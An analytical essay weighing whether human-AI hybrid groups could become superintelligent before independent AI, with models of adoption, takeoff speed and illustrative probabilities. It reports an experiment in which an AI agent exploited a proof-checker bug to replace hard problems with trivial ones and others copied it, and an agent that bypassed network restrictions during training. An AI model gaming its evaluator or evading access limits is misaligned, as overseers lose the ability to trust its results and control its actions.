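In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that intelligence depends on rich interaction with the outside world through senses and movement. A program trying to make itself smarter inside a closed computer would lack that interaction. He concluded that superhuman intelligence could emerge only in a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the global brain.

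Heylighen's claim looks wrong for mathematics and software, because the AI systems of 2026 have produced results in both without a body. Genewein and colleagues list some of them. One system produced a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Another translated a program of 500,000 lines into a different programming language in under two weeks. A third found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted the repairs.

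He could reply that these systems learned from human writing, which records what billions of people found out by living in the world. On this view, AI's knowledge of the world is secondhand, and it will get stuck when it needs an idea that nobody has written down. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed a similar limit, which the paper calls the abstraction barrier. He suspects that models trained on human concepts can recombine them but cannot form new ones from raw experience. To illustrate this, Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian science. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or a theory of gravity. That is plausible, but no scholar of the time could have done it either, and it took a whole society several centuries to get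 there.

The weakest step in Heylighen's argument is from AI needing contact with the world to AI needing people. An AI could get that contact through sensors, robots and automated laboratories, or practise in simulations. It also isn't clear that more contact is the remedy. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence, who argues almost the reverse of Heylighen. Lawrence thinks people form deep abstractions because they can take in and send out so little information, and that machines with fast connections may never need to form them.

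A weaker version of Heylighen's argument still holds. Much of the world is still easiest to reach through people, and the twenty thousand researchers already have laboratories, patients and colleagues, so they would have an advantage in any field where the important facts come from experiments. But a drug trial takes as long as the body takes to respond, whoever designed it, so slow experiments give people more time to organise without putting them ahead.

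Today's AI systems also have weaknesses that have little to do with bodies, such as being poor at learning continuously from experience, at very long tasks and at robust planning. These weaknesses matter a great deal in research, and for now people can make up for them. But many researchers are working on all of them, so it would be surprising if every one lasted for decades.

### What people would supply

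Another argument for including people comes from history. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social life, not from better individual brains. Among primates, intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language let each generation build on what the last had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. A person might direct many agents and, at other times, share one with many other people.

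This is a good reason to expect that groups will matter, but it doesn't show that the groups need people. People would make up about 4 per cent of the members if there were 200 billion agents, and about 0.4 per cent if there were two trillion. Evans and colleagues accept that most of the minds will be non-biological. Their own experiments suggest how AI could work without people, since models that generate their own criticism need less of it from humans. They studied reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and found that the models simulate an argument between several points of view without having been trained to do so. When the researchers strengthened this argument, the models became more accurate.

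Their plans for mixed institutions have the same difficulty. They want people and agents to fill well-defined roles, like the judge and jury in a courtroom, and they think the role matters more than who fills it. If so, an AI could take over any role it performed better than a person. They would keep people involved partly so that no single intelligence regulates itself. That is a strong argument for giving people power over AI, but a person can hold a veto without improving the group's thinking.

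People may contribute more by judging whether an AI is really getting better. A self-improving AI needs some measure of success, and it may learn to exploit any flaw in that measure. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others.

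A few people with authority over the conference could have ended the cheating in minutes. But the agents had already noticed it and lacked the power to act, which the organisers could have given to another AI. Genewein and colleagues also expect that once AI is superhuman, people will be unable to judge its results, or at least to judge them fast enough. People might therefore supply what the group lacks at first, but lose the ability to do so as it approached superintelligence, when the scenario depends on it most.

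People will presumably continue to know what they want better than any machine does. Genewein and colleagues point out that even a superintelligence would need people to direct it to produce results that are useful to them. People may always be needed for this, but the role makes them more like customers of the system than part of it.

### Whether the gains would compound

Suppose that people do have something to add, and that software can connect thousands of them well, which no experiment has tested. The hybrid must then keep improving, with each gain making the next one easier. Genewein and colleagues describe three ways for this to happen, all of which have counterparts in human evolution:

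- A system can improve its basic design, as genes do over generations.
- It can store useful results, such as tools and proofs, so that nobody has to work them out again.
- It can divide work among specialists, which frees resources to support more specialists. Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had had to hunt or farm for his food.

People may still be ahead of AI in specialisation. Groups of AI agents today are often copies of one general model with different instructions, so they gain mainly by working in parallel. Twenty thousand researchers trained in different fields would bring variety that the copies lack.

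People can change the basic design of software, however, but not their own. Peter Voss, an AI developer, used this difference in *Why Machines Will Become Hyper-Intelligent Before Humans Do* (2001) to argue that software is much easier than people to experiment on and upgrade. An engineer can copy a program a thousand times, alter every copy and keep only the best by morning, which nobody can do with a person. Voss's argument is strongest against plans to enhance people themselves, for example with implants. A hybrid can upgrade its software as quickly as anyone else can, so its people slow it down only when the work has to wait for them.

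Most of a hybrid's growth would be in its AI. Research tends to get harder as a field matures, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. A group of twenty thousand people would have to find and train 340,000 more to grow by that much. AI researchers would be far easier to add. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after a little over a year.

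This may be why people hardly appear in Genewein and colleagues' account of how superintelligence could arise. Their four pathways are scaling up present methods, discovering new ones, combining many AI agents into groups, and using AI to improve AI. The pathway through groups closely resembles the hybrid scenario, except that every member is an AI. It takes human organisations as its model, but an AI chief executive could talk to every employee individually. Mixed groups of people and AI come up only in passing. One of the many research questions listed is how such a group could keep its beliefs reliable when some members are far more intelligent than others.

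The omission is weaker evidence against hybrids than it seems, because all four pathways start from human-level AI. Genewein and colleagues do not consider whether a group of people with less capable AI could become superintelligent before that point.

### How long the gap stays open

A hybrid's main hope of coming first is that it could manage with weaker AI than an independent system would need. Suppose independent AI needs R times as much effective compute as the hybrid's software, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. Once its software is good enough, the hybrid has

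log R / log g years

in which to recruit its members, organise them and learn to work as one system.

Suppose, for illustration, that R is 1,000. At tenfold annual growth, the hybrid has three years before the software can do without people. Genewein and colleagues got the tenfold figure by multiplying yearly factors of about 1.5 for chips, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms, then rounding down. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would give annual growth of 4.5 times, and the hybrid would have about 4.6 years. A large company can easily take that long to change how it works. Nobody knows the real value of R, and independent AI may turn out to lack something that compute can't provide. But the formula shows why rapid progress in AI both helps the hybrid, by bringing good enough software sooner, and hurts it, by shortening the time before that software can work without people.

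The hybrid's own success would put pressure on it to drop its people. Suppose a task takes ten hours of work by AI and one hour of human judgement:

| Speed of the AI | Time with people | Time without people | Gain in speed from removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 11 hours | 10 hours | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 2 hours | 1 hour | 2 times |
| 100 times faster | 1.1 hours | 0.1 hours | 11 times |

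A company that would not give up its experts' judgement for a 10 per cent gain in speed might do so for an elevenfold gain, even if the results got slightly worse. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect any tasks that still require people to become bottlenecks, increasing the incentive to automate them.

A small minority of AI safety researchers expect independent AI to arrive much more suddenly. They think large language models, the technology behind most of today's AI, will never become superintelligent, because their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text. They point to the brain as evidence that a better way of learning exists, since people invented computers and rockets with much the same brains as their distant ancestors. Once someone finds a comparable algorithm, they argue, it might run on a single gaming graphics card. They guess that getting from its first impressive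 results to superintelligence would take no more than about 30 person-years of work, spread over less than two years, and possibly only one training run.

If they are right, the hybrid might have plenty of time. Language models would keep their weaknesses until someone found the new algorithm, perhaps for 5 to 25 years, and people could compensate for those weaknesses in the meantime. But that period would end with almost no warning, and a hybrid that was not superintelligent by then would have lost its chance to come first.

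There are good reasons to doubt the argument. Technologies that could make a lot of money rarely improve so abruptly, because many people are already looking for each improvement. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so one graphics card looks far too small. Developers also now train language models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and the new mathematics of 2026 is hard to explain as imitation.

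### Would a slowdown help the hybrid?

In 2026 some AI companies began to hold back their own work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer. In September one of its agents got around network restrictions during training, and the company said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The same month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to coordinate the pace of progress (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

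Slower progress helps a hybrid only if its software is already good enough, in which case g falls and people have longer to organise. A pause before then delays both the hybrid and its competitor. A pause like OpenAI's in September could even set the hybrid back, because a group of researchers needs AI that can use tools.

Limits on autonomy would help more. If the law required a person to approve an AI's important actions, a hybrid could comply easily, while an independent AI would have to become something like a hybrid. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that a new OpenAI model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A model like that might be too dangerous to leave alone but still useful to people who checked each step. However, compulsory approval could become like the insurance manager's, keeping people in the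 system whether or not they improve its results.

It is also unclear how long such limits would last. Genewein and colleagues think accidents and public opposition could slow AI down, but that economic and military competition could outweigh both. OpenAI's pauses were voluntary, and a competitor that did not pause would catch up or pull ahead.

### Putting numbers on the premises

Neither Genewein and colleagues nor Evans and colleagues give a probability that a hybrid will come first. In surveys, AI forecasters usually estimate when machines will reach some level of ability, which doesn't show whether a group of people and machines would get there sooner. The probabilities below are therefore illustrative, not estimates. Each is conditional on the premises above it being true.

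| Premise | Hopeful | Middling | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stays weak at something that matters | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| People can supply what it lacks | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| They can work together closely enough | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The gains compound | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| It happens before AI closes the gap | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **All five** | **27%** | **4%** | **0.4%** |

Someone who finds every premise more likely than not can still arrive at a combined probability of about one in four. The timing premise has the lowest figure in every column because it requires people to reorganise themselves faster than engineers improve software, and engineers have been improving it very fast.

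Multiplying in this way can make the conclusion of a long argument seem less likely than it is, because the premises are connected and judging each one separately ignores that. For example, if AI turns out to have a weakness that resists years of research, people are more likely to have time to organise, so the last figure should be higher than if it were estimated on its own. Independent AI also depends on premises that could fail. Suppose a hybrid has a 4 per cent chance of coming first, independent AI has a 60 per cent chance, and there is a 36 per cent chance that neither arrives this century. If some superintelligence does arrive this century, the chance that the first was a hybrid is then 4/64, or about 6 per cent.

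The choice of threshold can matter more than any of these figures. The table uses the organisational threshold, but by Weyl's standard, groups came first thousands of years ago.

### First, or a stage on the way

People who predict that humans and machines will reach superintelligence together often mean that people will use AI to help build an independent superintelligence. This is much more likely than the hybrid scenario, because the partnership only has to speed up AI research and doesn't have to become superintelligent itself. People already use AI to write research code, design chips and produce training data for the next AI, and this work may lead to an independent superintelligence.

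Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, described a global brain of this kind in the early 2000s. In its first phase, computers and networks help people work together. In the second, the network becomes a mind in its own right, or several minds, and the third is the singularity. Heylighen thought the network would always need people, but in Goertzel's version they could matter less with each phase. The hybrid comes first only if the network becomes superintelligent while people are still doing some of the important thinking. Genewein and colleagues cite later work by Montes and Goertzel in support of a network whose members are all specialised AI systems.

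A hybrid could also come first and later be overtaken. For example, a hybrid might become superintelligent in 2035 and an independent AI in 2037. Those two years could matter a great deal, because the hybrid's members might decide how to build the independent AI, or whether to build it at all. The probabilities in the table count any lead, whether it lasts two years or two centuries. To stay ahead permanently, people would have to keep improving the results of every later generation of AI, and of these arguments, only Heylighen's gives a reason to think they could.

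## How fast such a system could spread

If a hybrid held the lead for only two years, its effect on the world would depend heavily on how many people joined it in that time. Vernor Vinge used the term "infectiousness" for how fast a group mind can acquire new members and resources. A hybrid would need both, because signing up a million people in a week would gain it little unless it also had the computing power to serve them and some way to show them how it worked.

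### Reasons to expect fast spread

New technologies have usually spread slowly. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examined the spread of 15 technologies across 166 countries over the past two centuries, and estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies arrived sooner. Many of the older ones first needed expensive construction, such as railway track.

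A hybrid that people join through a screen would avoid most of that delay. Its members are already alive and trained in their fields, and most own a phone or laptop with a good connection. Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users, while ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Facebook was probably slower partly because it launched in 2004, when few people had a phone that could run it.

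Software also costs very little to copy. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", AI agents that run all the time, watch a user's email and calendar, and act without waiting for a prompt. By early December they were available worldwide on its $20-a-month plan, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). A dot works much more closely with its user than an ordinary chatbot does, and subscribers needed no new equipment to get one.

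Each new member could also make the group more attractive to the next. When another laboratory joins the twenty thousand researchers, it brings its record of failed experiments, so other members can avoid repeating them. Each extra member adds less as the group grows, but a laboratory that stays out still falls further behind as its competitors join.

Some employers already put similar pressure on their staff. He, Agarwal and colleagues mention in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) that Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

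Running the software costs much more than copying it. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), reports that one in five respondents said operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. The software company that He and colleagues studied spent $42 per developer on one AI coding tool in July 2025 and $856 in April 2026. At the April rate, the software would cost about $205 million a year for the twenty thousand researchers, which a large company could afford, and about $10 trillion a year for a billion people. The price of a given amount of AI work has fallen, but Tinkoff and colleagues report that the amount people use has risen even faster. For now, only a much lighter form of use could reach a billion people.

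### The adoption curve

Economists often describe the spread of a technology with a logistic curve. If p is the share of eventual users who have already joined, then

dp/dt = r p (1 − p)

Growth is slow at first because there are few members to recruit others or set an example, and slow at the end because there are few people left to recruit. The constant r is the growth rate when hardly anyone has joined. The solution is

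p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the moment when half of the eventual users have joined. Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = r(t − t₀)

At 10 per cent adoption p/(1 − p) is 1/9, and at 90 per cent it is 9. The time between the two is therefore

ln(81) / r ≈ 4.39/r years

If r is 1 a year, going from 10 to 90 per cent takes 4.4 years. Getting to 10 per cent can take much longer. The table starts with twenty thousand members and assumes that a billion people will eventually join:

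| r (per year) | 20,000 members to 10% | 10% to 90% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.2 years | 8.8 years | 26.0 years |
| 1 | 8.6 years | 4.4 years | 13.0 years |
| 2 | 4.3 years | 2.2 years | 6.5 years |

The growth rate r depends on how many newcomers each member can bring in a year. If every member trains one newcomer a year, the group at first doubles each year, which makes r about 0.7. If software does most of the training and each member needs to help only occasionally, r could be much higher.

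Actual growth might not follow the curve. A company that already had a billion users could invite all of them at once and skip the slow start. But a system that is useful mainly because of its other members has little to offer the first few, so it might never spread.

Implants would spread differently, because the number of operations would limit growth even if everyone wanted one. Suppose 10,000 surgical teams each did five operations a day, 250 days a year:

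10,000 × 5 × 250 = 12.5 million people a year

At that rate, ten thousand teams would take 80 years to reach a billion people. Ten thousand is also a generous assumption, since Neuralink has so far given its implant to only a few dozen people. If each implant had to be replaced after 20 years, the teams could never keep more than 250 million people equipped, because by then they would be spending all their time on replacements. Reaching a billion people in ten years would take 80,000 teams, and other patients would need many of their surgeons. A device that worked without surgery would avoid this limit, though it would probably carry less information.

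### How fast people are adopting AI

Nobody can measure the spread of a hybrid superintelligence before one exists, but the spread of ordinary AI gives some idea of r. A Chinese technology site lists the weekly user numbers that OpenAI has disclosed for ChatGPT, in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026):

| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| October 2024 | 250 million |
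| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million |
| End of August 2026 | over 1 billion |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

If six billion people, roughly everyone who is online, will eventually use it, then r was about 1.3 in the year to October 2025 and about 0.5 in the year after that. A lower ceiling would raise both figures, but growth would still have slowed.

ChatGPT's growth has also been uneven. Darth Sahara's *ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю* (2026) cites a report in The Information that ChatGPT was approaching a billion weekly users about seven months later than OpenAI had planned. It then gained about 200 million users in two months, according to OpenAI figures reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

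These figures don't distinguish someone who asks one question a week from someone who works with the program all day. Paying for the program is a better sign of regular use, though still a weak one, and about one user in twelve pays.

For firms, the best long series comes from a US Census Bureau survey run every two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", a question meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). EIG, an American research organisation, reports that the share answering yes rose from 4.6 per cent at the beginning of 2024 to 10 per cent in September 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and 17.3 per cent said yes. That share had reached 24.6 per cent by early October 2026, according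 to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

The apparent jump between September and November came with the new wording, so the two series need separate treatment. If every firm will eventually use AI, r was about 0.5 under both the old and new questions. At that rate, adoption takes nearly nine years to go from 10 to 90 per cent, and would reach 90 per cent of American firms in about 2033. Many tiny businesses may never have much use for AI, in which case the ceiling is lower and a larger share of the eventual adopters already use it.

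Larger firms are more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts the same survey by firm size and reports recent use at 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8 per cent of those with 20 to 49. A hybrid grows by adding people, so the number of people in firms that use AI matters more than the number of firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18 per cent of firms that used AI last winter employed 32 per cent of workers.

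Other sources give much higher figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026, though the data seem to come from Ramp, a payments company whose customers may not be typical. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that among small firms that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86 per cent used AI, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Those firms aren't typical either, but the gap between use and full integration matters for the scenario because a hybrid requires integration.

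### From use to results

People can adopt AI long before it changes what they produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They compared programmers who had started using AI tools with similar ones a year earlier who had not. Programmers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, increased their output by these amounts:

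| What they produced | Multiple of earlier output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at each stage because someone still has to decide what to build, check it and prepare it for users. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. For a single stage in which both matter equally, output Q would depend on AI output X and human effort H as follows:

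Q = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, so does Q. Doubling the AI's output raises Q to only 1.21, and even unlimited AI output would raise it to no more than 1.26. Doubling both X and H would double Q. The equal weights are only for illustration, but Q would also level off in a hybrid that kept adding AI agents without adding people to judge their work.

The extra releases have not clearly helped anyone yet. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where many of the benefits could be.

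In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied asked engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed each month. In records from 802 developers, the average number of changes each submitted rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Across the whole company, submissions roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check.

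The company kept up mostly by automating. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Reviewers approved more and more changes without comment, much like the insurance manager.

However, developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and the researchers found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. This crude version of the removal test suggests that the missing reviews had added little, or that automated review had replaced what they added. But these measures would miss slower damage, such as code becoming harder to understand, which the company might not discover for years.

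Profits have moved even less. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 80 per cent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. People may overrate their own productivity. Profits can also stay flat when AI works well, because competitors who all adopt it may have to pass the savings on to customers. Still, if AI had transformed most of these organisations, more respondents would probably have noticed an effect on profit.

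### Do people have to learn the violin?

Douglas Engelbart's tools for augmenting the intellect are a cautionary example, because they did not spread as he hoped. Macroresilience's *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* quotes the computer scientist Alan Kay, who said that Engelbart was trying to make a violin, and that most people don't want to learn the violin. Engelbart wanted a system that rewarded years of practice, and cared little whether it was easy to use on the first day.

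Macroresilience accepts this explanation for ordinary consumers but not for professionals, who often learn difficult tools when their income depends on it. Its explanation for professionals is that employers want the best performance from the whole system at the lowest cost, and can often get it by making the machine smarter and the operator less skilled. Investment banks, for example, moved much of the knowledge needed to price complicated financial products from traders to software. Less skilled staff are also cheaper and easier to replace, but they have too little practice to take over when the machine fails.

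If Kay was right, modern AI removes much of the obstacle to the spread of a hybrid system, because people can use it by asking for what they want in ordinary language. If employers were the problem, the tools that need the least from people will spread fastest, and the result will look less and less like a hybrid.

Some evidence suggests that AI can be easy to start using and still reward practice. One group of researchers estimates that a developer's output rose by about 12 per cent on first using AI, then reached about 1.5 times its pre-AI level after three months and twice that pre-AI level after nine. The researchers could not separate the effect of practice from improvements in the AI during that time, and the most productive people may also have used it most. Even so, developers did not have to master the tools before finding them useful.

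Nine months may be close to the shortest time to expect. The company was enthusiastic about AI and set no limits on spending, so the researchers treat their result as an upper bound on what is typical. The result also measures how well individuals learned to use a tool, while members of a larger hybrid would have to learn when to trust one another's results, which problems to hand over and when to work separately. If each organisation had to discover this for itself, a successful method would spread much more slowly than the software.

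### Reorganisation, law and trust

Most organisations would have to change how they work before they could join a hybrid. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 6 per cent of respondents credited AI with at least 5 per cent of their organisation's operating profit and described its value as significant. Nearly three quarters of that group had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. Redesign may cause the success, or well-run organisations may be better at both redesigning workflows and profiting from AI. Tara Balakrishnan, a co-author of the survey, thinks the limit is increasingly how much change an organisation can absorb.

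Old systems make integration harder. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by about 44 per cent in code repositories started since 2022, but by only about 12 per cent in older ones, a gain that could have been due to chance. New organisations may therefore be the first to work as hybrids, while older ones either imitate them or lose business to them. This turnover can take a decade or more, because organisations such as hospitals and car makers can survive for years after a better-organised competitor appears.

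The law could slow growth even where everyone wanted to join. The twenty thousand researchers would need to share patients' records across hospitals and countries, and each hospital's lawyers would want to know who could see them. Members from competing drug companies might break competition law by coordinating their research. Licensing rules would require a qualified person to sign some decisions. AI companies may also restrict who can use their strongest models. OpenAI's dots reached different places at different times. Mediasat reports that some customers in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland had to wait until December, and that dots can pay for purchases only in the United States, where the user must confirm every payment.

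Confirming each payment is sensible while people are still learning how far to trust an agent. Trust would be harder to establish in a group, because members would also have to trust strangers. Fast growth would make it easier for a dishonest member to get in, and one false result could reach every laboratory within minutes. The group could keep newcomers' results separate until existing members had reproduced them, but then each newcomer would create work before contributing anything useful.

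### Years or decades

A single person working closely with AI is the hybrid that could spread fastest. The software is already in hundreds of millions of homes and offices, and if American firms keep adopting AI at the recent rate, most would be using it within about five years. Making full use of it would take somewhat longer. These hybrids would not amount to a superintelligence, because nothing would connect one person's thinking to another's.

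Large groups that share records, divide up their work and check one another's results would probably spread more slowly. One well-run company might reorganise itself in a year or two, but if organisations in general adopted the method half as fast as American firms have adopted AI, r would be about 0.25, and adoption would take nearly 18 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. AI that could redesign workflows and train new members might shorten this to several years, though it might also leave people with less to do.

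Hybrids that depend on surgery would take decades to spread, even after the operation became safe enough for healthy people. Until then, almost everyone in a hybrid of a billion people would have to connect by screen, keyboard or voice.

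## Why fast spread need not mean a sudden jump

A change can be very fast without a sudden jump. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares such a change to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only a little higher than the one a millimetre away. The essay discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected AI to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. A hybrid that went from 10 to 90 per cent of its eventual members in four years would similarly be spreading fast but without a jump. People could see it coming and start to adapt, which a true jump would give them no time to do.

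### Years of progress in one step

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a discontinuity, or sudden jump, by how many years early it arrives compared with the previous rate of progress. Suppose the best machine five years ago reached 600 units, and performance had been improving by two units a year. A new machine reaches 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the new machine is 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large.

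Of 38 trends examined because they seemed likely to contain jumps, 20 did. Only ten events produced a large jump that stood clearly apart from the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons, for example, increased the energy released per weight of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have.

Jumps were much more common in single features of a product than in measures of how well it did its job. Thirteen of 16 trends in features, such as the size of ships, contained a jump, compared with two of six trends in performance, and neither of those two jumps was large. Effects on society can be smoother still. Penicillin cures syphilis, but American deaths from the disease show no sudden drop equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

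World output is about the broadest measure there is, so this record is evidence that it would rise smoothly. The record is only a rough guide, because AI Impacts chose the trends by hand and last updated the study substantially in 2020, before anyone could link people through capable AI.

The result also depends on the time between measurements. Book production in Western Europe shows four jumps of more than a century, but the data has figures only every 50 or 100 years. A steady rise lasting 30 years could look like a single step in such data.

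### What counts as a fast takeoff

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains that he expected a slow takeoff to give governments and other institutions time to respond.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test that uses the economy instead. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. At 3 per cent growth, output takes about 23 years to double, so even a "slow" takeoff would involve extraordinary growth. He applied the same idea to other periods, so an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

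Daniel Kokotajlo checked this against estimates of world output that go back to long before farming. He found only two periods in which output doubled without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. The first was between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began, and the second was between 4000 and 3000 BC. Records for the first are very sparse. Even the Industrial Revolution was slow by this test, though *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* points out that it still looks like a sudden jump on a graph covering thousands of years.

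The word "slow" can also mislead people about dates. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff might finish sooner than a sudden one, because people would use AI to improve AI throughout. A hybrid that spread while it was still fairly weak would be an example, since its early members could help build the later versions.

### What happens to output as people join

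A simple model shows how much the spread of a hybrid could do by itself. Let a be the share of people who have joined, and suppose that joining makes each of them m times as productive. If output would have been 1 without the hybrid, it is now

Y = 1 + (m − 1)a

With m = 3, output rises from 1 when nobody has joined to 3 when everybody has. If a follows the logistic curve from the previous section, the hybrid adds

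growth = (m − 1) r a(1 − a) / [1 + (m − 1)a]

to the economy's ordinary growth. This is highest when

a = 1/(1 + √m)

and its value at that point is

r(√m − 1)/(√m + 1)

For m = 3 and r = 1, growth peaks at about 27 per cent a year, when about 37 per cent of people have joined. The peak comes before half have joined because each new member raises output by a larger percentage while output is still low.

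In the twelve months around the peak, membership rises from 26 to 49 per cent and output rises by 30 per cent. Ordinary growth of 3 per cent would need about nine years to achieve that. But the nine years of progress are spread over a year, and what an observer sees depends on how often the figures come out:

| Time between measurements | Rise in output from the hybrid | Apparent discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
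| One day | 0.07% | 9 days |
| One month | 2.3% | 9 months |
| One year | 30% | 9 years |
| Five years | 152% | 31 years |

The curve is the same in every row. With yearly data it falls just short of a moderate discontinuity, and with data every five years it easily qualifies as one. Measuring more often shrinks the apparent jump towards zero, whereas a true jump would stay the same size.

The formula also implies that growth from people joining never exceeds r, however large m is. If joining made people 100 times as productive and r were 1, this growth would peak at 82 per cent a year.

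The main example passes one version of Christiano's test and fails the other. With ordinary growth continuing alongside the spread, the quickest doubling of output takes about 2.6 years. Output never doubles in one year, so the takeoff is slow by the four-year and one-year version. The broader version requires an earlier doubling in about ten years, and there would not have been one, so the example would fail, like Kokotajlo's two prehistoric cases. If r were 0.25, the rate suggested earlier for organisations, the quickest doubling would take about seven and a half years. Ordinary growth doubles output in 23 years, which is less than four times as long, so the slower spread would pass both versions.

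The early stages of growth can also be hard to see in world output. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this point about AI, which could improve gradually for years while it was too small a part of the economy to affect the total. At r = 1, a hybrid would take 8.6 years to grow from 20,000 to 100 million of its eventual billion members, and in the main example output would rise by only 20 per cent. Over the next 4.4 years, output would rise from 1.2 to 2.8 times its initial level. Counting members would give years of warning before this surge in output.

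The model treats m as fixed, although a larger group may be more useful to each member. If m instead grows with membership, so that m = 1 + 2a, output is 1 + 2a², and growth peaks at about 34 per cent a year when 55 per cent have joined. Output rises later and more steeply than with a fixed m, but still smoothly.

The model is most likely to be misleading if m measures the wrong thing. Among the programmers on GitHub, for example, the amount of code rose far more than the number of releases. An m of 3 has to mean three times as many finished results that other people want, which would be remarkable across a whole economy.

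### Why unfinished versions matter

Christiano expects a slow takeoff mainly because he thinks a slightly worse version of a powerful AI will usually come first and have nearly as much effect. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that small improvements in a technology can have sudden effects. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but the prototypes were not working aeroplanes that flew a fifth as fast. Yudkowsky also thinks that cutting the time to design a vaccine from a day to an hour achieves little while approval takes months.

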